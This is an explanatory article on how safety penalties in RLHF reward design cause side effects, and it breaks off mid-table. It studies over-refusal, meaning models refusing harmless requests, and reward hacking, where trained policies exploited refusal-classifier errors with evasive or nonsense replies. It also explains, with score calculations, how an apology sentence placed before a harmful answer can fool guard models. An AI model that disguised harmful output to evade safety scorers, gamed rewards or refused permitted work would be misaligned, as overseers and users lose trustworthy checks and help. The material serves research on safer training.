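# Side effects of adding safety penalties to the reward when fine-tuning language models

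## How preference-based training works and where a safety penalty enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for fine-tuning language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People compare pairs of model answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Developers also want the language model to refuse to help with things like weapons and fraud, so some of them subtract points from the same score for unsafe answers or add points for refusals. The best-known side effect is over-refusal, where the model also refuses harmless requests.

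### The training loop

RLHF starts from a model that can already follow instructions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) takes OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 as the canonical recipe. OpenAI first trained the model on roughly 10,000 questions with good answers, then collected comparisons of responses to 33,000 prompts (a prompt is whatever the user types), then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. Researchers call the model in training the policy. For any prompt $x$, the policy assigns a probability to every possible response $y$, and training shifts those probabilities.

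Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, split RLHF into feedback collection, reward modelling and policy optimisation. For the feedback, annotators read two responses to one prompt and pick the better. For the reward model, developers usually take a copy of a language model and give it a new output layer that produces a single number, the preference reward $r(x,y)$. They fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for pairwise contests:

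$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If one response scores one point higher than another, an annotator is expected to prefer it about 73% of the time. If it scores two points higher, the figure is about 88%. Fitting adjusts the reward model until the responses that annotators chose have a high predicted probability of being preferred.

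Then the reinforcement learning begins. The policy samples one or more responses to a prompt and the reward model scores them. The algorithm turns each score into an advantage, which measures how much better the response did than expected, and updates the policy's parameters $\theta$ in proportion to it:

$$\Delta\theta \propto A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

A positive advantage makes the sampled response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Apart from any separate terms in the loss, the reward affects the policy only through the advantage.

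The common algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the expected reward. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains an extra network, the value model, to predict the reward from each point in the response. It also clips its updates, so a token contributes no further gradient once the policy has moved its probability far enough in the desired direction. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), has no value model. It samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the expected reward, which it subtracts from each response's reward. The formula in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Together, these two steps are called group normalisation.

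### The best policy, and a zero that means nothing

A reward model is only an imitation of human judgement, and a policy that trains against it for long enough will find its mistakes. Developers therefore usually charge the policy for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. The charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state the usual objective as

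$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. For any policy $\pi$, the objective on a given prompt equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \| \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. It is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward.

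Suppose a harmless prompt has only two possible responses, a full answer and a refusal, and the reference model answers 90% of the time. The answer gets a reward of 1, the refusal gets 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The best policy raises the odds of answering from 9:1 to $9e^{2}$, about 66:1, and refuses less than 2% of the time. If a safety check misclassifies the answer as unsafe and subtracts 2 from its reward, the odds become $9e^{-2}$, about 1.2:1, and the best policy refuses this harmless request 45% of the time. This refusal rate is optimal for the altered reward, so it occurs even when the training algorithm works correctly.

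Adding 5 points to both responses, however, does not change their probabilities, because each weight and $Z(x)$ are multiplied by $e^{10}$ and the factors cancel. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that two reward functions imply the same preferences and the same best policy if they differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Comparisons cannot determine that amount, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two responses' rewards. A reward of zero therefore has no special meaning. A response that scores −3 may be the best one available for its prompt, while a response to another prompt that scores +3 may be poor. Many developers shift the scores so that they average zero, but this is a convention and does not make zero a measure of quality.

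If a developer subtracts the same amount from the reward for every response to a suspicious prompt, including refusals, the optimal policy does not change. A penalty changes the optimal policy only if it differs between responses to the same prompt, which in practice often means that refusals are not penalized. Any scheme that multiplies the preference reward, or checks whether it is above zero, also depends on a zero point that annotators did not set.

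### Where safety can enter

Safety can enter training as early as the comparison labels. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers had crowdworkers try to provoke the model into bad behaviour and mark which of two responses was more harmful. The total reward was the preference score minus the KL penalty, with no separate safety term.

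The most direct place is a subtraction. A safety scorer, which may be a trained cost model, a classifier or a rule-based grader, gives each response an unsafeness score $c(x,y)$, and the policy trains on

$$r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y)$$

The quantity subtracted is the safety penalty, and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight.

Developers can also add a bonus to the reward for refusing. If the only possible responses are an answer and a refusal, this is equivalent to a penalty, because adding two points to the refusal and subtracting two from the answer differ only by a constant, which cancels out. The two methods differ if the model can also give a safe partial answer. A penalty on unsafe content doesn't change that answer's score, whereas a refusal bonus puts it at a disadvantage relative to refusing. A bonus may also reward a response that only has the form of a refusal. *Safe RLHF* (2023) contains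 a response from an early model, Beaver-v1, to a question about the ideal murder weapon. The model declined, described what would make a weapon suitable, and then declined again. A grader that checks for refusals could well have rewarded this response.

OpenAI's earlier reasoning models learned partly from rewards for correct refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the reward that replaced this in GPT-5, a product $h \cdot s$ of a helpfulness score and a safety score, both between 0 and 1. A gate is a blunter method that gives a response its full preference reward if it passes a safety check and a fixed low score if it fails. Finally, a developer can impose a constraint that sets how much unsafe output is tolerable. Training then raises or lowers the penalty's weight, called a multiplier in this setting, until the policy meets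 the constraint.

### A changed objective and a changed learning signal

A safety term can change which policy is optimal and whether training reaches it, and arguments about penalties often confuse these two effects. For the usual objective with a KL term, we can work out the optimal policy by hand from the formula for $\pi^*$. Whether training reaches it depends on the advantages and on which responses the policy samples.

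A change to the reward can affect the training updates without changing which policy is best. For example, adding 10 points to every reward leaves the best policy the same, but it makes the updates much noisier in a basic policy-gradient algorithm that doesn't compare rewards with an expected value. Lambert's derivation shows that subtracting a baseline that depends only on the prompt reduces this noise without changing the average update. A worse problem arises when the best policy would answer a prompt but the current policy refuses in every response that GRPO samples. If the refusals all earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, so that prompt gives the policy no push towards answering, however well an answer would have scored.

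The values of $\beta$ used in practice give the reward more weight than the KL penalty. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* sets $\beta$ to 0.001 and notes that the KL penalty might be completely unnecessary. The divergence was typically below 100, so the penalty was less than 0.1 points. With $\beta$ this small, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies the odds of one response over another by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, relative to the starting model, and the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on the highest-scoring responses. The paper's measurements suggest that the policy stayed close to the starting model for most of training, so it probably stopped far short of that optimum. This was fortunate, because the reward models became less reliable at high scores.

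Lambert reports that KL penalties have become less common as developers moved towards training on problems with checkable answers, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* omits them from its mathematics training. Without a KL penalty, the best policy always produces the highest-scoring response, and the reference model is only the starting point for training. A safety penalty then changes the best policy only where it changes which response scores highest, though it can still change every update during training.

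### What the penalty should achieve

The intended objective is for the model to help as much as possible when helping is safe, and to decline or redirect only when it is not. Three example requests follow.

A model should decline to explain how to build a bomb, preferably giving a reason and a safer direction, but it should explain how to kill a Linux process, which means stopping a running program. Yuan and colleagues give a borderline example in which a user asks for the minimum current, battery type, lead length and circuit resistance needed to ignite a pyrogen, a material common in fireworks, from 25 metres away. The user may be preparing a display or building something much more harmful. The intended response gives general guidance without specifying a working firing circuit.

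The reward should be higher for a refusal than for a full answer on the bomb prompt, higher for a full answer than for a refusal on the Linux process prompt, and highest for a partial answer on the pyrogen prompt. A safety term works only if all of these orderings hold. A model that refuses every prompt gets only the bomb prompt right. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) similarly notes that an assistant that answers "I don't know" to every question would be harmless but completely useless.

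People will argue about the borderline case. Yuan and colleagues found that o3, an OpenAI model trained on refusals, supplied the full calculation when the request was worded neutrally, but refused flatly when the user asked for the same information starting with "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance". GPT-5 withheld the numbers even when the wording was neutral, and offered the relevant fireworks standards, a checklist for vendors and a circuit template without values. A licensed pyrotechnician might reasonably call that over-refusal. OpenAI's criterion is whether a response would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. Another developer could draw the line elsewhere, and improving the reward would not settle which of them is right.

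### Over-refusal in the chat models of 2022 and 2023

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Anthropic, 2022) reports that many policies trained early in the project gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness, and they traced this to the labels. Crowdworkers had picked the more harmful response in each pair, so the data showed the model what to avoid but almost nothing about what makes an excellent reply to a harmful request. Replying "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good score. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem.

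The same company's earlier assistant often refused controversial questions, and after one objectionable query it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. *Constitutional AI*, which the company published by the end of that year, attributes this to crowdworkers rewarding evasive responses to harmful inputs.

In 2023, the public began to notice that chat models sometimes refused harmless requests. Meta's Llama 2 chat models became notorious for this. A common test at the time was to ask about killing a Linux process, and one model replied with a lecture on the ethics of harming processes "or any other living being". Later that year, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 declined to help a user kill the Python processes on the user's own server. People began to say that such models had had "too much RLHF".

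Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, thinks this complaint is misdirected. In Lambert's view, the training method produced the balance between safety and other abilities that the developers' goals and data guidelines called for, and deployment choices such as the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model) also contributed. Anthropic's diagnosis of its own labels supports this view, as does a later experiment in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) that used no reward. The researchers fine-tuned small open models by imitation alone, on toxic prompts paired with safe refusals. The two larger models then resisted more than 90% of harmful prompts, but rejection rates on prompts that only looked toxic exceeded 20%. The tendency to refuse appeared early in training, and the researchers attribute it to refusal spreading from toxic prompts to others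 that the model represents similarly.

That experiment shows that over-refusal can occur without reinforcement learning, but the reward may still contribute to it. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI compared two models with the same architecture and the same amount of safety training, one trained on refusals and the other with the product reward and its accompanying examples. They report that the second was substantially more helpful when its output was safe, and safer on borderline requests. OpenAI was evaluating its own method, and the comparison changed the demonstrations along with the reward, but the result still suggests that the form of training matters. Over-refusal can also persist after training on correct safety labels, according to *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026), which finds that existing remedies do little to explain why.

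The crude failures have become rarer, as Lambert notes, and developers now have tests for them. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes two from 2024, XSTest and OR-Bench, which consist of harmless prompts in risky-sounding language. But *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) finds that safety training often makes models more likely to refuse harmless requests. Training a model to reason before it answers helps, though Kim and Kumar think the reasoning can be a "rubber stamp" for a response that was already fixed.

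## Choosing what to penalise, and how harmless requests get caught

The choice of what a safety scorer measures determines which responses earn the policy more reward. For the earlier prompt about killing a Linux process, suppose a full answer earns a preference reward of 1, a refusal earns 0, and the safety penalty is 2 points.

Of four possible scorers, only one that rates harm in the response rewards answering a harmless question about how to kill a Linux process more than refusing it. Under that scorer, the answer incurs no penalty, so it keeps its 1 point and beats the refusal's 0. If the scorer rates risk in the prompt instead, the word "kill" may be enough to trigger the penalty. Penalising every response to that prompt wouldn't change which one scores higher, so the developer has to exempt refusals, and the answer then scores −1 against the refusal's 0. A list of banned words has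 the same effect, because a useful answer has to mention the Linux command "kill". If the scorer detects refusals and adds 2 points for each, the answer scores 1 and the refusal scores 2.

A policy that refuses everything can get a perfect safety score from any of these scorers, but its advantage over a helpful policy depends on the scorer. If the scorer measures harm in the response without error, refusing harmless prompts gains nothing and loses the reward for helping. A prompt-risk scorer rewards refusal on every prompt that looks dangerous, and it penalises a safe partial answer to the pyrogen question as much as a working firing circuit. A banned-word list rewards refusal wherever a good answer needs a listed word, though the refusal has to be vague, since "I can't help you build a bomb" would itself be penalised. The list also misses harmful answers that use other words. A refusal detector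 rewards refusal on every prompt. Developers can limit the bonus to prompts labelled "harmful", but the policy then also gets the bonus for refusing harmless prompts that are mislabelled. Rule-based graders combine several such checks.

The natural choice is to penalise harm in the response, but measuring that harm requires a classifier, and classifiers make mistakes. If a classifier flags a harmless answer, that answer can receive a lower reward than a refusal, and larger penalty weights make this more likely.

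### Guard models and the refusal cue

Many developers already have such a classifier in the form of a guard model, a language model trained to read a prompt and a response and label the response harmful or unharmful. Companies mostly use guards to filter a chatbot's output, but the same label can serve as the unsafeness score $c(x,y)$ in training. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested whether guards really respond to harm.

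In some datasets used to train guard models, almost all refusals are labelled "unharmful". WildGuardMix, a widely used dataset, contains 21,286 responses to harmful prompts, including 10,651 refusals, all labelled "unharmful". In a second dataset, GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled "harmful". This happens because people who build these datasets often get their unharmful responses from safety-trained models, which refuse, and their harmful ones from models without safety training, which comply. A guard can therefore do well on such data by looking for the apology typical of a refusal.

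The researchers then inserted one sentence, such as "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request," into harmful responses and left the rest of the text unchanged. They tried three refusal sentences on each response and counted how often at least one changed the guard's label from harmful to unharmful. As a control, they repeated the procedure with three sentences that were not refusals, including "The capital of France is Paris."

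WildGuard-7B, trained on WildGuardMix, did worst. When a refusal sentence was added at the start, its label changed on 37.7% of the harmful responses in one test set, against 0.7% for the controls. It had caught only 67.4% of those responses without the added sentence, so the refusal sentences undid more than half of its correct detections. Two GuardReasoner models, trained on GR-Train, changed their labels on 21.7% and 16.0%. The problem also affected guards whose developers have not described their training data. The smallest LlamaGuard3 model changed its label on 39.1% of harmful responses in a second test set when the sentence came at the end. Qwen3Guard-8B changed far fewer labels, 6.0% in the first test set against 3.9% for the controls.

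Smaller guards usually did worse than larger ones from the same family, by 6 to 8 points on average. This matters for training because the scorer has to run on every sampled response, which takes much less compute with a small guard.

The effect also grew as the inserted refusal became more complete. For WildGuard-7B, "fulfill your request" alone changed no labels, "I cannot" changed 4.6% of labels, and "I cannot fulfill your request" changed 21.4%. Adding an apology raised this to 37.7%. The guard seems to respond to the meaning of a refusal, so the problem would be hard to fix by deleting a few phrases.

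Some of the guards also output a separate label for whether the response is a refusal. When an inserted sentence changed the harm label, it also changed the refusal label in only 19% to 66% of cases, depending on the guard. A developer who checked only the refusal label would therefore miss many of the changed harm labels.

Feng and colleagues did not train a policy against any of these guards, so what a policy would learn has to be inferred from the incentives. Suppose the rewards are the same as in the Linux example, but the prompt is harmful and WildGuard-7B decides when to subtract the 2 points. It catches a harmful answer about 67% of the time, so the average penalty is about 1.35 and the answer scores about −0.35 on average, below the 0 for an honest refusal. If the policy puts the apology in front of the same harmful answer, the guard catches it only about 30% of the time (assuming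 the apology doesn't make the guard catch answers it had missed). The average penalty falls to about 0.6 and the average score rises to about 0.4, so the disguised answer scores higher than the honest refusal unless the reward model deducts more than 0.4 points for the odd opening.

A policy can learn to add refusal wording to harmful answers only if it sometimes samples such responses. At least one model has produced something similar. Beaver-v1's response to a question about the ideal murder weapon contained a refusal, then an answer, then another refusal. The study used only harmful responses, so its figures don't show whether a refusal sentence also stops a guard from wrongly flagging harmless answers. If it does, the reward would also favour refusal wording on harmless prompts.

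Better training data may prevent the problem. The Aegis2 dataset includes 5,200 synthetic safe responses, many of which offer an alternative, explain the harm or change the subject instead of simply refusing. Two guard models trained on this data or a derivative of it changed their labels on 5.6% and 4.9% of harmful responses, close to their control rates of 5.3% and 3.6%. The comparison is only suggestive, because these models may differ from the others in more than their training data.

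Feng and colleagues also repaired existing guards without retraining them. In each guard, they found the attention heads and neurons responsible for the shortcut, between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components, and switched them off. Across seven guards, the average rate of changed labels in the first test set fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, while accuracy on unmodified responses barely changed. The smaller GuardReasoner model still changed its label in 11.7% of cases, and a policy under training would have thousands of attempts to find the remaining cases.

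### Four rewards for one task

The best controlled evidence of what happens when a policy trains against a flawed scorer comes from unlearning, where developers train a model to stop revealing particular knowledge. Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, used GRPO to make models forget ten famous people, among them Karl Marx, Bruce Lee and Jennifer Lopez. Facts about Bruce Lee aren't dangerous, but the reward, like a safety penalty, has to suppress one kind of content while keeping the model useful. When asked about Lee's martial art, the model was supposed to give a useful answer about martial arts in general, with nothing specific to Lee.

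The researchers kept the training procedure fixed and changed the reward.

- The word-match reward pays 1 if the response contains no forbidden term for that person, and 0 otherwise.
- The anti-refusal reward is $F(0.4 + 0.6N)$, where $F$ is the word-match reward and $N$ is a classifier's probability that the response is not a refusal.
- The rubric reward gives 0 to anything the same classifier marks as a refusal. A language model then grades the rest, from 0 for revealing information about the person up to 1 for a useful answer on the broader topic.
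- The refusal reward pays the classifier's probability that the response is a refusal.

A policy that always refuses, without naming the person, would earn 1 from the word-match reward, close to 1 from the refusal reward, and nothing from the rubric. It would earn about 0.4 from the anti-refusal reward, which is still more than the 0 for an answer with a forbidden term.

The models were Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Before GRPO, the researchers gave them a short round of supervised training on broad-topic answers. Afterwards, a different judge model labelled each policy's responses to 60 held-out prompts per person. These are the median results for the smallest and largest models.

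| Reward | Model size | Useful on the broader topic | Reveals target information | Refuses or avoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word match | 0.5B | 5.8% | 2.5% | 98.3% |
| Anti-refusal | 0.5B | 90.8% | 57.5% | 20.0% |
| Rubric | 0.5B | 98.3% | 0.8% | 70.8% |
| Refusal | 0.5B | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Word match | 7B | 95.8% | 50.0% | 18.3% |
| Anti-refusal | 7B | 97.5% | 36.7% | 45.8% |
| Rubric | 7B | 98.3% | 1.7% | 77.5% |
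| Refusal | 7B | 9.2% | 6.7% | 95.0% |

The labels can overlap, and the last column includes answers that avoid the topic. An answer that discusses martial arts but not Lee can therefore count as both useful and avoidant, which probably explains the rubric's high figures in that column.

The word-match reward has no term for refusal, but the small models learned to refuse almost everything because refusing is an easy way to avoid a list of words. The largest model kept answering and revealed the information in half its answers, presumably in words that weren't on the list. Discouraging refusal kept the models answering, but they still leaked a lot. Only the rubric produced useful answers with few leaks at every model size.

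The models also exploited errors in the refusal classifier. One policy with the anti-refusal reward, trained without the supervised stage, responded to a question about Karl Marx with several paragraphs about its guidelines as an AI and an "Edict on Maintaining Internet Information Security". The classifier did not count this as a refusal, although the response didn't answer the question. A policy with the refusal reward, when asked about Marlon Brando's acting technique, replied "This method is transformative", which the classifier wrongly scored as a refusal. No item in the rubric checked accuracy, so a response to the Bruce Lee question got the full reward although it was generic and contained doubtful claims about martial arts films.

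The standard benchmark, RWKU, didn't detect most of this. It tests whether models have forgotten real-world knowledge, and one of its scores measures how much a model's answers still overlap with the facts it should forget. For the 3-billion-parameter model, that score fell by 0.22 with the anti-refusal reward and by 0.26 with the refusal reward. But on the held-out prompts, the model gave useful broad answers 95% of the time with the anti-refusal reward and 6.7% of the time with the refusal reward. A refusal doesn't overlap with the forbidden facts, so the benchmark counts it as successful forgetting. Safety benchmarks that count only harmful responses also fail to distinguish refusals from useful, harmless answers.

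A good reward was not enough on its own either. Without the supervised stage, training with the rubric made progress for only five of the ten people at 0.5B, two at 1.5B, one at 3B and none at 7B. The larger models did worse because they almost never sampled the broad-topic answers that the rubric rewarded.

Each combination of model, reward and person had a single training run, and language models did all the judging, so small differences in the table mean little, but the gap between 98% and 0% useful answers is large. Penalising bad content did not specify what the policy should produce instead. The most reliable reward both penalised bad content and specified the replacement.

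### Refusal triggers

Even if the scorer makes no mistakes and every training example has the right label, harmless requests can still get caught, because training on one prompt changes the model's behaviour on others.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examines the harmless parts of harmful prompts. One training prompt asks how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal sensitive documents from an office. Most of that prompt is harmless, including the office, the cabinet, the documents and the request for steps. A model that learns to refuse the whole prompt may also come to associate refusal with these harmless parts, which the researchers call refusal triggers. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training prompt and keep the rest, which turned the example into a question about retrieving documents from a cabinet legally. They kept a rewritten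 prompt only if GPT-4o would answer it.

An "uncensored" version of Llama 3 refused just 3.6% of these harmless rewrites. Fine-tuning it to refuse harmful prompts raised that rate to 71.4%. The training data also included ordinary instructions with helpful answers, which received 80% of the weight in the loss. When GPT-4o reworded the rewrites to be less and less like the original, the refusal rate fell to 70.6%, 64.3% and finally 45.4%. The model therefore refused most often when prompts resembled the harmful training data, but it also refused some that shared little more than a general topic with it.

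In a related test on Llama 2, the internal representations of harmless questions were closer to the refusal triggers when the model refused the questions than when it answered them. This fits the explanation, but a correlation can't show that the resemblance caused the refusals.

The fix is to train the model on the triggers, paired with helpful answers. Xue and colleagues compared 248 of these examples with about 22,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. After supervised fine-tuning with Alpaca, the Llama 3 model refused 95.8% of the school maths problems in GSM8K, a benchmark with no safety content. With the 248 matched examples, it refused 1%. On the hardest prompts in the over-refusal test OR-Bench, refusals fell from 99.9% to 59.2%, still far above the original 16.8%.

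The researchers also ran a version with reinforcement learning, using a rule-based reward that checked whether responses were harmful. Refusals spread less widely in this version. With Alpaca as the harmless data, the model refused none of the maths problems, but it refused 98.5% of the hard OR-Bench prompts and 67% of the harmless prompts in JailbreakBench. With matched examples, those rates fell to 57.1% and 18%.

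The model was less safe with the matched examples than with Alpaca. In the same reinforcement-learning runs, harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe prompts, succeeded 25.3% of the time with the matched examples and 8.2% with Alpaca. The rate for the untrained model was 85.7%. The study counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so it would have counted a safe response that was worded differently as a successful attack. The true difference in safety may be smaller than these figures suggest.

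### How one update moves another prompt

Refusal triggers describe which harmless prompts get refused. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* proposes an explanation of how this happens in a single training step, for supervised fine-tuning on correctly labelled prompts.

Start with a harmless prompt $x$ that looks risky, such as the Linux question, and compare two responses to it, a refusal and a helpful answer. Their refusal preference margin is

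$$m(\theta) = \log p_\theta(y_{\text{refuse}} \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y_{\text{help}} \mid x)$$

If $m$ rises, the refusal has become more likely relative to the answer.

Suppose we train the model for one step on harmful prompts only, each paired with a refusal. Let $\bar g$ be the average gradient of the loss on those prompts and $\eta$ the learning rate. The step changes the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta\bar g$. The Linux prompt is not among the training examples, but the step can still change the model's response to it because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt.

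To find the effect on $m$, imagine two more gradients that this step doesn't use. Let $g_{\text{refuse}}$ be the gradient that would teach the model to refuse the Linux prompt, and $g_{\text{help}}$ the gradient that would teach it to answer. Each is the gradient of a negative log-probability, so the gradient of $m$ is $g_{\text{help}} - g_{\text{refuse}}$. For a small step,

$$m(\theta - \eta\bar g) - m(\theta) \approx \eta\,\langle g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{help}},\; \bar g\rangle$$

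The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when two gradients point in broadly the same direction. The update on harmful prompts makes the model more likely to refuse the Linux question whenever $\bar g$ has a larger inner product with the gradient for refusing it than with the gradient for answering it.

A model trained to refuse harmful requests is likely to refuse some harmless ones too. Refusals to different prompts use much the same words, so learning to produce one helps the model produce others, whereas a helpful answer about Linux has little in common with a refusal to explain bomb-making.

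This effect could build up over many steps. In an invented example where the inner product with $\bar g$ is 0.5 for refusing and 0.2 for answering, and $\eta$ is 0.1, one step raises the margin by 0.03 and the odds of refusing by about 3%. After 100 such steps, the margin has risen by 3 and the odds are about 20 times as high, provided that the alignment stays the same and no other training counteracts the change.

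The researchers then stacked the gradients from many harmful prompts and extracted the ten directions that account for most of their variation, which they call the refusal subspace. They split the inner product into $A$, the part inside this subspace, and $R$, the part outside it. If $A > |R|$, the total is positive, and a small enough step raises the margin. $A + R > 0$ would be enough for this, but the stricter condition also shows that the increase comes mainly from the refusal subspace.

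They checked the condition on Gemma-7B and two Llama 2 models, using 200 harmful prompts and 200 risky-looking harmless ones kept out of training. The refusal subspace contained 82% to 89% of the average harmful gradient's squared length. The condition held for 70% to 84% of the harmless prompts, with no steady decline over five passes through the training data. The gradients of plainly harmless prompts had little similarity to those of harmful prompts, so the argument mainly explains refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

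The paper doesn't claim that this is the only cause of over-refusal. It doesn't test reinforcement learning either, but part of its argument still applies there. When a refusal to a harmful prompt gets a positive advantage, the update moves the policy in the same direction as supervised training would, so it should have the same side effect on the Linux prompt. Updates that make a harmful answer less likely, because of a negative advantage, are a different case that the experiments don't cover.

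### Repairs to the reward and the gradient

Kim and Kumar address the rubber-stamp problem by giving competing rewards to the model's reasoning and its final answer. Two other fixes change the gradient instead of the reward.

GOAL, the method in *Revisiting Over-refusal*, needs training examples of risky-looking harmless prompts with helpful answers. It takes the gradient $g$ from each of these examples and removes the part that lies in the refusal subspace:

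$$\tilde g = g - Pg$$

The matrix $P$ projects a gradient onto the subspace. The step still teaches the model to answer, but no longer moves along the main directions of the harmful gradients. GOAL adds a second loss that pushes apart the model's internal representations of harmful prompts and harmless prompts that look risky, because the two are distinguishable in the middle layers but increasingly overlap in later ones.

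The ablation shows what each part contributes. These are the rates at which the models answered the hard OR-Bench prompts, where higher is better.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | With projection only | Full GOAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 62.3% | 58.1% | 66.0% | 70.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 26.5% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 77.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.0% | 59.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% |

All the trained models used the same 500 examples, including 100 harmless prompts that looked risky. For the Llama models, most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning on those examples. Projection added 6 to 11 points across the three models, and safety on JailbreakBench stayed within a point of ordinary fine-tuning. But on PHTest, another over-refusal test, projection alone left Llama 2 7B about one point below ordinary fine-tuning.

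According to the argument above, updates on harmful prompts lead the model to refuse harmless requests, but GOAL leaves those updates unchanged. The researchers considered weakening them but thought that the model might then stop refusing requests it should refuse. The updates therefore still make the model more likely to refuse, and GOAL only keeps the harmless examples from adding to that effect.

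*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) changes the safety update to keep safety training from damaging a model's general abilities. Its method, NSPO, is a version of GRPO that takes its safety reward from a guard model, Llama Guard 4.

Consider one layer with weights $W$. Feed the original model a sample of ordinary text and collect the layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix $K$, so that the layer's outputs are $WK$. If safety training changes the weights by $\Delta$, the outputs become

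$$(W + \Delta)K = WK + \Delta K$$

When $\Delta K = 0$, the outputs on this text don't change. Changes with this property form the null space of $K$. NSPO finds the directions that ordinary inputs hardly use and projects each safety gradient onto them before updating the weights. The protection is approximate because ordinary inputs still use some of these directions slightly. NSPO drops the KL term because the projection already limits what training can change.

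Niu and colleagues built $K$ from 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, maths and code. They trained on about 11,000 safety examples and no general ones. On HarmBench, another test of harmful requests, the share that succeeded fell from 7.5% to 0.2% for Llama 3 8B and from 13.8% to 0.5% for Qwen2.5 7B. Llama's score on GSM8K rose from 75.4% to 76.4%, and Qwen's score on the harder MATH benchmark stayed at about 75%. The largest loss was just under 3 points, in Llama's win rate on the instruction-following test AlpacaEval. By comparison, plain GRPO without a KL term made the models safe but reduced their general ability, while adding the KL term preserved ability but severely reduced safety.

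These results show that a safety reward need not make a model worse at maths. They do not show whether it causes over-refusal, because none of the seven safety and seven capability benchmarks tests for that. The projection does not protect the prompts most at risk of being wrongly refused, such as questions about killing processes or igniting fireworks, because the sample of ordinary text was not meant to cover them. It is also unclear whether the scorer has the refusal-cue shortcut. Feng and colleagues found it in LlamaGuard3, an earlier guard in the same line, but did not test the version that NSPO uses.

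A developer could add harmless prompts that look risky to the sample. But when Niu and colleagues enlarged the sample from 500 to 2,000 examples, general ability improved and safety got worse, because fewer directions were left for the safety updates. Risky-looking prompts might worsen this trade-off because their internal representations overlap with those of harmful prompts in the later layers. Protecting the model's responses to the harmless prompts could therefore block the changes it needs to refuse harmful ones.

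## Combining the penalty with the preference reward

The policy trains on a single reward, so the developer must combine each response's helpfulness and safety scores into one number. The formula determines how much helpfulness can offset harm and how much an error in either score can affect what the policy learns.

### Sum, gate and product

Let $h$ be the helpfulness score and $s$ the safety score, both between 0 and 1, with $s = 1$ for a fully safe response. The usual formulas for combining them are the product $h \cdot s$, a weighted sum $h + ws$ with a weight $w$ that the developer chooses, and a gate that replaces $h$ with a fixed low score if the response fails a safety check.

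The weighted sum $h + ws$ is equivalent to the subtraction $r - \lambda c$. If the unsafeness score is $c = 1 - s$, then $h + ws = h - wc + w$. The last $w$ is the same for every response, so it cancels when responses are compared, and the $w$ multiplying $c$ corresponds to the penalty weight $\lambda$.

Take the request for a circuit that ignites a pyrogen from 25 metres away. Suppose the policy can give the full circuit, some general guidance or a bare refusal, with these scores:

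| Response | $h$ | $s$ | Sum, $w=1$ | Sum, $w=5$ | Gate at −1 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful full answer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Safe partial answer | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 | 5.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
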